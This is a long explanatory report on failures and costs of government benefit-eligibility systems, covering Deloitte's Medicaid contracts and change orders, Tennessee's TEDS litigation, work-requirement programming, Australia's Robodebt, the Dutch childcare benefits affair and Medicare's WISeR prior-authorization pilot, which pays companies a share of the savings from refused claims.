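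In Kentucky, Beverly Likens lost her Medicaid in June 2023, partly because of a fault that also stopped her from reapplying online. A lawyer got her cover restored quickly. The state submitted a change order, but the first phase of the repair did not arrive until April 2024, and the second followed in July. In the ten months before the first phase, anyone else who met the same fault needed a lawyer or a helpful caseworker. The repair cost $522,455 for more than 3,500 hours of work, just under $150 an hour.

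Georgia's system took back too much money from families the state had overpaid. Federal rules limit how much of a household's food aid a state can withhold each month, but some families lost their entire benefit. Officials identified the defect in April 2022 and received a report that it might have affected more than 25,000 cases. Deloitte installed a fix in February 2024. The fix did not correct existing cases, so the state needed a change order for a mass update, with a target date of March 1, 2024.

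Deloitte estimated that Georgia's 35 change requests for 2023 would take more than 104,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work for one person. At Kentucky's hourly rate, that work would cost about $15.5 million.

Texas staff use workarounds, doing by hand what the software should do. The state had 45 of them in 2023, and one was almost 14 years old. Deloitte wrote in its contract that workarounds let operations continue without affecting benefits, and that reducing them was a top priority. The state agency admits that complex ones can slow staff down. Taxpayers pay for that extra time through the agency's payroll, so it is not part of the $295 million contract.

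### What counts as a defect

Deloitte says it repairs its own defects at no charge and bills only for changes. "We don't get a change request to fix an issue," its spokesperson Karen Walsh told KFF Health News. Jamie Perkins, who spent years trying to correct Colorado's confusing Medicaid letters, disagreed. She said the state was paying Deloitte to fix problems it had made, and called this "a really perverse reward system".

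Much depends on whether the state and Deloitte classify a problem as a defect. Florida gained federal approval in 2022 to cover new mothers for 12 months after birth instead of two. In April 2023, state officials discovered that the system had gone back to two months. A state employee called this a glitch. Deloitte's manager testified that he did not believe it was a defect, but that the company had fixed it without charge. He added that a separate defect had stopped some historical data from loading and might have caused mothers to lose coverage, though he did not know how many.

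Kentucky's spokesperson described the fault that hurt Likens as a "limitation of the system rather than technical issues", and the state paid for the repair. In Michigan, the system had put disabled people into a plan that covers only family planning and sexual health. The state sent Deloitte a change request, which took effect in January 2025. A spokesperson said the purpose of the change was "not to correct system errors".

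Contracts usually define a defect as a departure from the specification, so the state pays for the repair when the specification itself was incomplete. Officials also have a reason to avoid the word "error", since they may be facing a lawsuit over it. The company and the state can therefore both prefer to call a mistake a change, which the public then pays for.

In Deloitte's defense, many change requests are for new work. Georgia's agency attributed its requests to new federal and state policies and changing business needs. States also decide which changes come first, and Smith said that some changes take only a day and that Deloitte is often not the cause of delays. Colorado reports that it has rewritten most of its letters, and its contract now covers problems that the contractor causes.

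Walsh has also said that anyone can find a fault at some moment in a system this large, and can find millions of people receiving benefits through it every day. That is true, but without an error rate, neither those millions nor the critics' individual cases show whether the system works well.

### Tennessee: the state in court, the vendor outside

Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, launched its new Eligibility Determination System (TEDS) in March 2019. DiJuana Davis of Nashville and her children lost their cover that year. In 2020 she and others brought a class action, which eventually had 35 named plaintiffs.

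The plaintiffs alleged that the software did not reliably check whether people qualified under several disability categories, and that TennCare failed to give proper notice or hearings. *Case Explainer* (Grusin and Edwards, 2024), a summary from the plaintiffs' side, describes serious problems with the system, its notices and access to hearings. A good notice and a prompt hearing can protect someone whom the software wrongly refuses, but in Tennessee the process could fail at each step. The state's director of member services accepted that there were "some design errors".

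After a five-day trial, Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled on August 26, 2024 that Tennessee had violated federal law and the Constitution. He wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits they are entitled to. He also found that TennCare knew the system was flawed. According to the Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*, the state violated due process in how it rechecked people's eligibility.

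The defendant was Stephen Smith, TennCare's director. Deloitte was not a party, so the ruling did not require it to do anything. The plaintiffs had asked the court to order Tennessee to restore coverage to people who had wrongly lost it, and state and federal taxpayers would pay for that coverage. The state later said it was deciding what to do next.

It is less clear whether Deloitte bore any cost. A TennCare spokesperson said that the state does not and would not "pay to fix vendor errors", which would mean that Deloitte corrected its own mistakes at its own expense. But this protects the state only when both sides agree that an error is the vendor's, and the design errors in TEDS could be either party's fault.

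Meanwhile, the contract's limit for change orders rose from $103.6 million to $417 million in the four years to 2023. Tennessee may have spent less than the limit, and the state attributes the increase to modernisation and new pandemic rules. The whole contract was worth $823 million at the time of the ruling and, according to NPR, $1.12 billion over a decade by July 2026.

### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

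In January 2024 the National Health Law Program, a legal advocacy group that also represented the Tennessee plaintiffs, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Deloitte. The commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and a complaint to it did not depend on a state's contract. The group argued that the same errors had recurred in Texas and other states, which showed that the company had failed. Smith called the allegations "without merit".

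KFF Health News reported in June 2024 that the commission had confirmed receiving the complaint and declined to comment further. No enforcement action is publicly known. The complaint faced a difficulty because the applicants had bought nothing from Deloitte, and most of the states that had were not complaining. Its emphasis on repetition was well chosen, though, because a national regulator could compare the systems in all 25 states, while a lawsuit in one state covers only that state's system.

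### The rush to build work requirements

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires many adults on Medicaid to show that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, unless they are exempt. States generally have to start by January 1, 2027. The act also makes states recheck millions of adults' Medicaid eligibility every six months and tightens SNAP rules. The Congressional Budget Office expects the work requirements alone to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034.

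The existing vendors are doing the programming. KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* (2026) reports company estimates from five states totaling at least $45.6 million.

| State | Vendor | Estimate | Work covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Accenture | $20.3 million | Work requirements and other Medicaid changes |
| Illinois | Deloitte | At least $12 million | Mostly the new law |
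| Wisconsin | Deloitte | About $10.2 million | Nearly $6 million for Medicaid, $4.2 million for SNAP |
| Vermont | Optum | $1.8 million | Assessing and adding the new limits |
| Kentucky | Deloitte | $1.6 million | First changes only |

These are early figures. Iowa's was at most $7 million in March 2025, when the state was planning only its own work requirement, and had almost tripled by July as the federal law added tasks.

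The Trump administration says it has negotiated lower prices, and Healthcare Dive reported that ten companies, including Deloitte, agreed to provide products and services for work requirements at low or no cost. Deloitte declined to answer questions about its discounts. Vermont officials found that Optum's discount applied to a separate module, which would have meant "moving to a new system when we don't have to". Discounts like this don't help states that are locked in to their existing systems.

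Wisconsin estimates that about 63,000 adults could lose coverage, which would save $532.6 million in a year, compared with nearly $6 million for the Medicaid software changes. But that estimate does not separate people who fail the requirement from people who meet it and lose coverage through a fault or missing paperwork. Because both groups would count as savings in the budget, Wisconsin would have no financial warning that its software was wrong. Similarly, Michigan's penalty account grew with every false accusation.

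Georgia had already tried a work requirement while Deloitte ran the state's eligibility system. Menchaca and Mansell put the first year's cost at $60 million, or about $8,000 for each person enrolled. They blame technical glitches for some of the trouble, and the state later checked people's work less often.

Georgia's $8,000 per person is a poor forecast for 2027 because building a system costs about the same for 7,500 people as for 100,000. Vermont expects to spend $5 million in fiscal 2027 on nearly 55,000 people, or about $91 each. Georgia's total is a more useful warning, since Menchaca and Mansell calculate that the federal government could owe more than $1.5 billion if every state spent $60 million.

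### New Hampshire's amendment

On March 2, 2026, the New Hampshire Department of Information Technology (2026) asked the governor and her council to add $12.5 million to the state's Deloitte contract without a tender, which would raise the contract's limit from $89.7 million to $102.2 million. It would be the sixth amendment since 2022. The department classed the purchase as sole-source because it raised the limit by more than 10%.

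The officials said they expected Deloitte to finish in time because it already maintained the system. They also said the state would face financial penalties if it missed the deadline, and warned that refusing could delay residents' benefits. By then the council had little choice, since a new supplier would have needed to win a tender and learn the system within months.

Federal money covers 88% of the increase, and New Hampshire pays the remaining $1.5 million or so. A federal grant pays for all of the work-requirement part. The amendment also includes a chatbot to help people with Medicaid questions and changes meant to reduce errors in food aid and speed up applications for long-term care.

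State officials promised to review case files and Deloitte's reports, and to check that the company met the contract's objectives. File reviews may well find people who wrongly lost coverage, but the officials' request set no limit on how many such cases the state would accept. The only financial penalties it mentioned were those the state itself might pay.

Other purchases also build on existing contracts. *How Shaq's Company Piggybacked Onto a $16M Medicaid Contract* (Liss, December 2026) reports on a company owned by the former basketball player Shaquille O'Neal that had entered this market.

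### Who would pay for the next errors

Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren and Raphael Warnock, spent a year asking the vendors about their terms. Their interim report of October 20, 2026 covers Deloitte, Conduent, Gainwell Technologies, General Dynamics Information Technology and Maximus. None of the five supplied the contracts the senators requested or the total number of people their systems had referred as possibly ineligible, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Democrats Seek Medicaid IT Penalties Ahead of 2027 Work Rule* (2026). Maximus said it does not build or run the core systems in question.

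The senators want vendors to report errors every quarter, pay penalties when system failures wrongly end someone's coverage, and make repairs at no extra cost to states. They also want independent audits and for contracts to be made public, but none of their proposals is in force.

Deloitte replied that its payments do not depend on how many people lose cover, and that government officials make the eligibility decisions. Conduent said that its pay generally falls when enrolment does. Both replies address the suspicion that companies profit directly from removing people, for which there is little evidence. The senators' main complaint is that vendors earn money from installing the new rules while states and enrollees bear the consequences of mistakes. This can be true of a vendor paid by the hour even if it doesn't want anyone to lose cover.

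The federal agency that runs Medicaid could act without waiting for 50 legislatures, because it already approves states' plans before paying 90% of the development cost. It could refuse to pay its share of a change order that fixes a vendor's mistake. It would first need a definition of a mistake that Deloitte and the states could not waive in their contracts.

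## Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair: failures in systems run by the state

Tighter contracts can prevent only the harm that outsourcing causes, and benefit systems that governments designed and ran themselves help show how much that is. Two of the worst failures on record happened in such systems. Australia demanded money from more than 400,000 people for debts it had calculated unlawfully. The Dutch tax administration made parents repay childcare benefit, often a whole year's worth, over small mistakes or no mistake at all. By the end of 2025, the Netherlands had spent about €6.9 billion on putting this right.

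### A year's income spread over 26 fortnights

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office mostly held yearly totals. From July 2015, in a scheme Australians called Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of records by computer and asked people to explain any difference. If someone didn't reply, or couldn't find old payslips, the software divided the yearly income by 26 and recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned the same amount every fortnight. The software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data.

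In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and draws the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and earns A$26,000 by the end of the year.

| | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
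| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the department would ask her for A$5,850.

Averaging can also overstate the benefit a claimant is due. Someone who claims all year, earning nothing one fortnight and A$200 the next, would average A$100 a fortnight and appear to be due the full benefit, which is A$650 a year too much. The method gives the right answer only if earnings are steady or stay within the range where the benefit falls at an even rate. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that these conditions are unlikely for people without standard full-time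 hours. Students are especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Michigan's MiDAS, which a company had coded, made the same mistake with quarterly wages.

### Four and a half years of warnings

The department treated the averaged figure as a debt unless the person disproved it, which could mean finding payslips from several years earlier. Staff had sometimes used averaging before, but had investigated only about 20,000 mismatches a year. At its peak, the automated scheme sent about that many letters in a week.

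Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion between July 2015 and November 2019. In 2014, government lawyers had advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, that averaging, the scheme's method, might not be consistent with the law. People who later appealed to a tribunal often won, but Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite numerous first-level decisions against averaging. Each decision settled only one person's case, and the tribunal did not publish them. The department could have appealed and obtained a public ruling, but it cancelled the individual debts and continued the scheme.

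The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2020 it cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) then examined why the lawyers, the tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the privacy regulator, who might have ended the scheme sooner, did not or could not. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the commission found that Robodebt produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

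The commission could demand evidence, and it received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard from 115 witnesses, according to its own announcement, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations and, in a sealed chapter, referred individuals for possible civil and criminal prosecution.

### Companies at the edges

Private firms played a small part in Robodebt. The department passed unpaid debts to collection companies, which earned commission on what they recovered, whether the debt was real or false, and had no way to tell the difference. But the collectors had not calculated the debts, and the department could have withdrawn any of them.

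The consulting firm PwC had a better chance to help, because the department hired it in 2017 for close to A$1 million to review the scheme. PwC drafted a report but never delivered a final version, and gave officials a slide presentation instead. A finished report would have been harder to ignore and easier for outsiders to request. But the department's tribunal defeats had already shown more plainly what was wrong, so PwC's report probably would not have ended the scheme.

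### What Australia has paid

The first class action reached court in November 2019 and settled a year later. In the settlement, the government agreed to repay A$751 million it had collected unlawfully and to pay A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. The interest averages about A$280 per person across 400,000 people.

In September 2024 the claimants' lawyers, Gordon Legal, appealed against the settlement their clients had accepted, relying on evidence the Royal Commission had since uncovered. A year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) required group members to register by March 6, 2026 to receive any payment, though the court later accepted late registrations until May. Justice Jonathan Beach approved the new settlement on June 23, 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims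 share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average payment will be about A$3,800.

| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Unlawfully collected money returned | 751 |
| Interest, paid in 2022 | 112 |
| Second settlement, compensation | 475 |
| Second settlement, administration (at most) | 60 |
| Second settlement, legal costs | 13.5 |
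| Debts cancelled before anyone paid them | about 979 |
| Total | about 2,390 |

SBS News puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which only makes sense if it includes the cancelled debts. Neither those debts nor the A$751 million was ever the government's money, so the new cost to taxpayers is the remaining A$660 million or so, not counting staff, the inquiry and the earlier legal bills.

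Fewer than a third of the people with unlawful debts will share in the second settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying people who chose an individual assessment in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. In September 2026, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits.

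### The Dutch rule that one mistake cost the whole year

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, and parents pay the rest. The state pays its part in advance and settles the exact amount later. For years the tax administration, which runs the benefit, read the law as all-or-nothing. Parents who could not prove they had paid their full share lost the benefit for the entire year.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000, and a parent pays €1,500 of the rest. Reducing the benefit in proportion to the unpaid €500 would recover about €417, but under the all-or-nothing rule the parent had to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that smaller recoveries were allowed. The agency also labelled many parents as guilty of intent or gross negligence, and those parents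 usually lost the right to repay in affordable instalments.

From 2013 the tax administration used a statistical model to help choose which applications to check. The model learned from past applications and gave new ones a risk score. Staff examined the highest-scoring applications without knowing why the model had picked them. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority, the country's privacy regulator, concluded that using this input was discriminatory and that the agency had unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. It fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Both fines moved money from one part of the state to another, so they mattered mostly for the accompanying findings.

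The model and the recovery rule did far more damage together than either would have done alone. A biased score led to an unfair check, and the all-or-nothing rule could then turn one missing receipt into a five-figure debt. With proportionate recovery, the same check might have ended in a bill for a few hundred euros. Rotterdam's welfare model also singled out migrants, but it was not paired with a rule that took back a year of benefits for a minor error.

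Nobody has shown how many of the victims the model selected. Investigators also pursued whole groups of parents because they used a childcare agency under suspicion. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, lists the five signs that assessors look for when they decide whether the agency was biased against a parent:

- It stopped the benefit without an individual assessment.
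- It asked for too wide a range of documents.
- It ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- It noticed that information was missing but did not ask for it.
- It refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

An official with a filing cabinet could do all five.

Sandra Palmen, who wrote the letter, is the state secretary in charge of the repair. In 2017, as a lawyer at the tax administration, she wrote an internal memo warning that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

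### How the repair is going

About 69,500 parents had come forward by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report by the Ministerie van Financiën. By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, as it told the Dutch lower house in written answers (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). Each gets at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400.

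Those payments had cost just over €1.7 billion by then, a quarter of the €6.9 billion spent. The repair also includes paying off parents' private debts, help from municipalities, and an organisation that employed the equivalent of 2,320 full-time staff at the start of 2025. The whole operation has a budget of €11.3 billion, and NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported in autumn 2026 that the total was heading towards €12 billion.

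The repair organisation has been slow throughout. Courts had ordered it to decide a case by a set date 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. The state owes parents a penalty payment each time. In June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that these payments no longer worked as an incentive, which is unsurprising when the officials who miss the deadlines don't pay the penalties themselves.

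Parents whose losses exceed the standard compensation can claim more, and over 20,000 had done so by June 2026. The original committee for these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the government is moving parents to two faster routes. One is SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien that works for the state under a service contract. The government therefore now depends on a contractor to repair harm it caused without one. SGH's agreements average more than €76,000. The state once expected 14,000 agreements a year from this route but has dropped that target as unrealistic. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH completes about 300 claims a month and needs to reach at least 675 for the government to make every parent an offer by the end of 2027. In July SGH had about 7,250 requests waiting, which would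 take two years at the current pace.

The Dutch compensation scheme has also produced errors in both directions. A quick first check missed 14,805 parents, about a third of those the government later recognised as victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that officials had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) says that NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the assessments, and that senior officials and ministers had ignored internal warnings. At €30,000 each, the wrongful payments would have cost at least €600 million, and the mistake would have slowed help for the real victims.

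Palmen called this account incorrect and incomplete. The dispute concerns parents whose benefit the agency stopped, saying they had not answered its letters. NRC's sources evidently thought records of posted letters undermined many of those parents' claims. Palmen replied that the records show only that a standard letter was sent, not whether or how the parent responded. She won't reassess anyone or take money back, because that would delay the repair and prolong families' uncertainty.

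Her point about the records is sound, but it doesn't show that NRC's number is wrong, and nobody can check the number without reassessments. The state has reversed the burden of proof a second time. Parents once had to prove that they had paid every euro, and now the state has to prove that it treated them fairly, which its records can't show. An undeserved €30,000 payment does less damage than an undeserved €10,000 debt, so this is the better way to err, but it is an expensive way to make up for poor files.

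The Dutch state's liability may still grow. On November 25, 2026, Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reported that a court in The Hague had held the state liable for harm to one affected parent's children, who had sued on their own behalf.

### Outsourcing, automation or the rule

Both governments ran these systems themselves and still failed to explain their results. Australians received debts without a usable account of the calculation, and Dutch staff received risk scores without the reasons for them. Both governments' own lawyers had warned them years before they stopped, and both governments made citizens prove that they owed nothing. Agencies in Michigan and Idaho behaved in much the same way, so the failures there should not be blamed mainly on their contractors.

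Automation explains part of the harm in Australia. Averaging was just as wrong when clerks did it, but a clerk could process fewer people and might notice that someone had been unemployed until January. Software mattered less in the Netherlands, where staff could have applied the all-or-nothing rule to every parent they checked without any model, and courts upheld the rule for years. The main similarity between the two cases is that an agency used a rule that produced false or greatly inflated debts, then enforced those debts against people who had little chance to object.

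### What a single owner changed

Because the Australian government owned the whole system, victims had one obvious defendant. The government could not claim that a supplier had misread its instructions, and no supplier could blame the government's rules, as Michigan's vendors did. The first Robodebt class action settled within a year, while Michigan's main one took more than eight years. Some of that difference comes from American rules on suing a state, which would have slowed the Michigan case even if the agency had written all of MiDAS itself.

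The inquiries also had fewer obstacles. A government investigating itself can't withhold its own formula as a supplier's trade secret, and in Australia the documents led to the second settlement, which brought the victims more money. But the power to compel evidence probably matters more than who owns the system, because a strong inquiry can also get evidence from companies. Britain's inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon accounting software took evidence from its supplier, Fujitsu.

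Compensation was also larger, because no liability cap applied and parliaments could vote whatever sum they thought fair. Taxpayers still pay for errors when a government runs its own system, but they also paid almost the whole bill in Michigan. Knowing that nobody else will pay might make a government more careful, although it did not in Australia or the Netherlands.

### The limits of two cases

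Robodebt and the Dutch affair show that this kind of harm can happen without outsourcing, but they don't rule out that outsourcing adds to it. A state that owns its system can switch off a bad rule without negotiating a change order, and a contract may well make errors last longer or cost more to fix. Measuring that effect would require error rates and repair times from similar programmes, some run by vendors and some by public staff. Most agencies don't publish either figure.

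Politics may also explain the compensation better than state ownership of the system does. Australia's Labor government took office in 2022 and set up an inquiry into Robodebt, which its Liberal predecessors had introduced. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland blamed "the heartless and disastrous policies of the former Liberal government" when she announced the A$475 million in compensation in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. A government that had designed the scheme might have defended the first settlement.

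Both cases are also famous because of their scale. A state-run system that wrongly refuses 500 people a year is unlikely to get a royal commission, so its errors tend to be left out of comparisons with outsourced systems.

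## Medicare's WISeR pilot: AI companies paid from refused claims

In an American pilot programme, six technology companies decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments, and their only fee is a share of the money saved by their refusals. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, covers part of Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans who are 65 or older or disabled. It began in six states on January 1, 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. The companies that collected Robodebt debts also earned commission, but on sums that the Australian government had calculated.

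### Permission before treatment

Prior authorization requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. Private insurers rely on it, including those that sell Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Traditional Medicare required it only for a short list of services, such as repeated non-emergency ambulance trips. For everything else, regional contractors processed the claims, and reviewers checked fewer than 1% by hand. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls the pilot one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in traditional Medicare to date.

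The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, picked 13 kinds of treatment that it considered prone to waste or fraud and rarely urgent. They include steroid injections into the spine for pain, implanted nerve stimulators, some neck surgery, keyhole surgery on arthritic knees, and skin substitutes for wounds that will not heal. According to WEDI (2025), a health data industry group, Cohere Health reviews requests in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington, and Zyter in Arizona.

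CMS let the companies use fixed rules, machine learning or other kinds of AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued CMS for the programme's records, says little is known about what each company uses (EFF, 2026). The software may approve a request on its own, but a clinician with relevant expertise has to review every refusal.

A company normally has three days to answer, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a specialist at the company. The doctor can also skip the request, treat the patient and send in the bill. The company then examines the medical records before Medicare pays.

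A formal appeal is possible only after Medicare rejects a claim, so a patient who goes without the treatment has nothing to appeal. If the company refuses a request as medically unnecessary, the doctor can still treat the patient, submit the claim and appeal after the rejection. But the doctor first has to warn the patient in writing that Medicare is unlikely to pay, so the patient may have to risk paying the full cost.

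### What a refusal earns

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) described the payment method in outline. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025), last revised in May 2026, supplies the numbers. For each refusal that stands, the company receives:

fee = average Medicare payment × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The average is what Medicare paid in the same area over the previous year for visits that included the treatment, excluding the patient's share. The discount removes savings Medicare would have made anyway. If the claims contractors already rejected 3% of bills for a treatment as medically unnecessary, the discount is 3%.

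The quality multiplier depends on a score for measures such as accuracy and speed. A company that earns at least 85% of the available points receives its full fee. One that earns 60% to 84% receives 95% of the fee, and one below 60% still receives 90%.

CMS waits at least 120 days after the end of each quarter before it settles the fees. It pays nothing for a refusal that the company reverses after the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days. It pays only once in that period for the same patient, doctor and treatment, so the company bears the cost of any extra reviews. If an appeal succeeds later, CMS takes the fee back. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents these rules, along with clinician review and regular audits, as safeguards against wrong refusals.

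The payment conditions appear to let a company keep its fee for a refusal that only delayed Medicare's spending. This could happen when the company approves a request that arrives more than 120 days after the first decision, because that request counts as new. It could also happen when a different doctor obtains the approval, because only requests from the same doctor count as resubmissions. CMS originally planned to hold the fee for up to a year if the doctor resubmitted, but the current guide mentions only the 120-day wait.

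Companies may also refuse a request because of technical errors in its paperwork. The shorter CMS summary describes the fee as payment for refusing requests that fall outside Medicare's coverage criteria, but none of the conditions in the guide concerns the reason for the refusal. A company could therefore earn as much for refusing a request over a paperwork error as for sparing a patient a useless operation.

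### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented, apart from the 25% rate and the 3% discount, which CMS uses as an illustration. Medicare would have paid $2,000 for a treatment, so the full fee for refusing it is $2,000 × 0.97 × 0.25, or $485. Software approves requests at almost no cost to the company. Refusing one costs $60 more for a clinician's time, and each successful challenge costs another $100.

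Suppose the company wrongly refuses 100 patients who qualify for the treatment. If nobody challenges the refusals, the company collects $48,500, spends $6,000 and gains $42,500. If doctors and patients get 20 of the refusals overturned, it keeps 80 fees worth $38,800, spends $8,000 and still gains $30,800. It loses money only if they get at least 73 overturned.

| Medicare would have paid | Company's fee | Wrong refusals that people must overturn, out of 100, before the company loses money |
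|---|---|---|
| $400 | $97 | 19 |
| $2,000 | $485 | 73 |
| $20,000 | $4,850 | 97 |

The incentive to refuse grows with the price of the treatment because a review costs about the same for any treatment. A fairly small number of successful appeals cancels the profit from wrongly refusing a $400 injection. For a $20,000 implant, wrong refusals are profitable unless nearly every patient appeals and wins, and few patients could afford to have the operation first and appeal afterwards.

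EFF points out that a low quality score reduces a company's pay by only 5% to 10%. That penalty is a bit stronger than it sounds, because it applies to every fee in the quarter. Suppose a company correctly refuses 900 requests for a $2,000 treatment and wrongly refuses another 100, 20 of which are overturned. If the mistakes cut its pay by 5%, it loses about $23,800 but still gains about $7,000 overall from the wrong refusals. If they cut its pay by 10%, it loses about $47,500 and would have earned more by approving all 100. But a company can miss up to 15% of the quality points without any penalty. And if a company already has the lowest score because it is slow, it can't lose any more pay this way, so its wrong refusals would be profitable again.

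Companies may not respond to these incentives as expected. Their clinicians have licences to protect, CMS can withhold payment or end an agreement, and the agreements come up for renewal after three years. But CMS also requires the companies to teach doctors which cases qualify, and a company that did this well would receive fewer bad requests and earn less.

### What the released records contain

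EFF sued CMS in March 2026 under the freedom of information law and published about 1,000 pages of records in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages on October 27. EFF says the records include the companies' agreements with CMS, weekly status reports and doctors' answers to a feedback survey.

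The October release also includes letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies within three months of the launch. Hanson (2026) quotes the letters and replies in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

| Company | What CMS raised | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | February 6: 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
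| Zyter, Arizona | February 27: it had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Said it had joined about a month late, the faults were technical, and it met deadlines from February 28 |
| Virtix, Washington | March 17: blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | February 20: its online portal was still not working after an extension to February 5 | None in the release |

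Zyter added that its technical problems had not affected the clinical review. That may well be true, but a patient whose approval letter hasn't been sent still doesn't know whether Medicare will pay, and neither does the clinic that has to schedule the procedure.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was missing functions and not fully tested, partly because the requirements kept changing. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, and wrote that this was "the only path available" because CMS would not delay the start. Automatic approvals earn no fee, so the company was willing to give up income. But in the March survey, Ohio doctors still reported waiting weeks for answers. One described waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that goes on the bill.

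Delays also occurred outside Ohio. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days, according to a status report. The pilot's design added steps even when the companies worked on time. Doctors who could not use a company's portal had to send requests through the regional claims contractor, a route that CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* warns may take longer than 72 hours.

The records also contain the first figures on refusals. According to EFF, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Virtix's refusal rate of more than half looks high for treatments that doctors had already chosen, but it doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. Doctors new to the process may have left out documents, and some requests were surely for treatment that Medicare's rules exclude. Only a blind review of a random sample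 of refusals could separate these causes from the effect of the fee.

CMS did act against Virtix over late decisions. The law firm Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that the agency found the company had missed its 72-hour deadlines and ordered it to submit a corrective action plan. Deadlines are the easiest part of the agreement to enforce, because anyone with the dates can check them. Indiana's contract with IBM had the same weakness, because its penalties for late decisions were in force long before any penalty for wrong ones.

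### The government's case on waste

Doctors in traditional Medicare earn more when they provide more care, and some treatments do little good. CMS cites an estimate that waste makes up about 25% of American health spending. It also cites a study that linked as many as 6,700 early deaths among Medicare patients to treatment by providers the government later prosecuted for fraud or abuse. Wrong approvals can therefore harm patients too, for example when an unnecessary operation injures someone.

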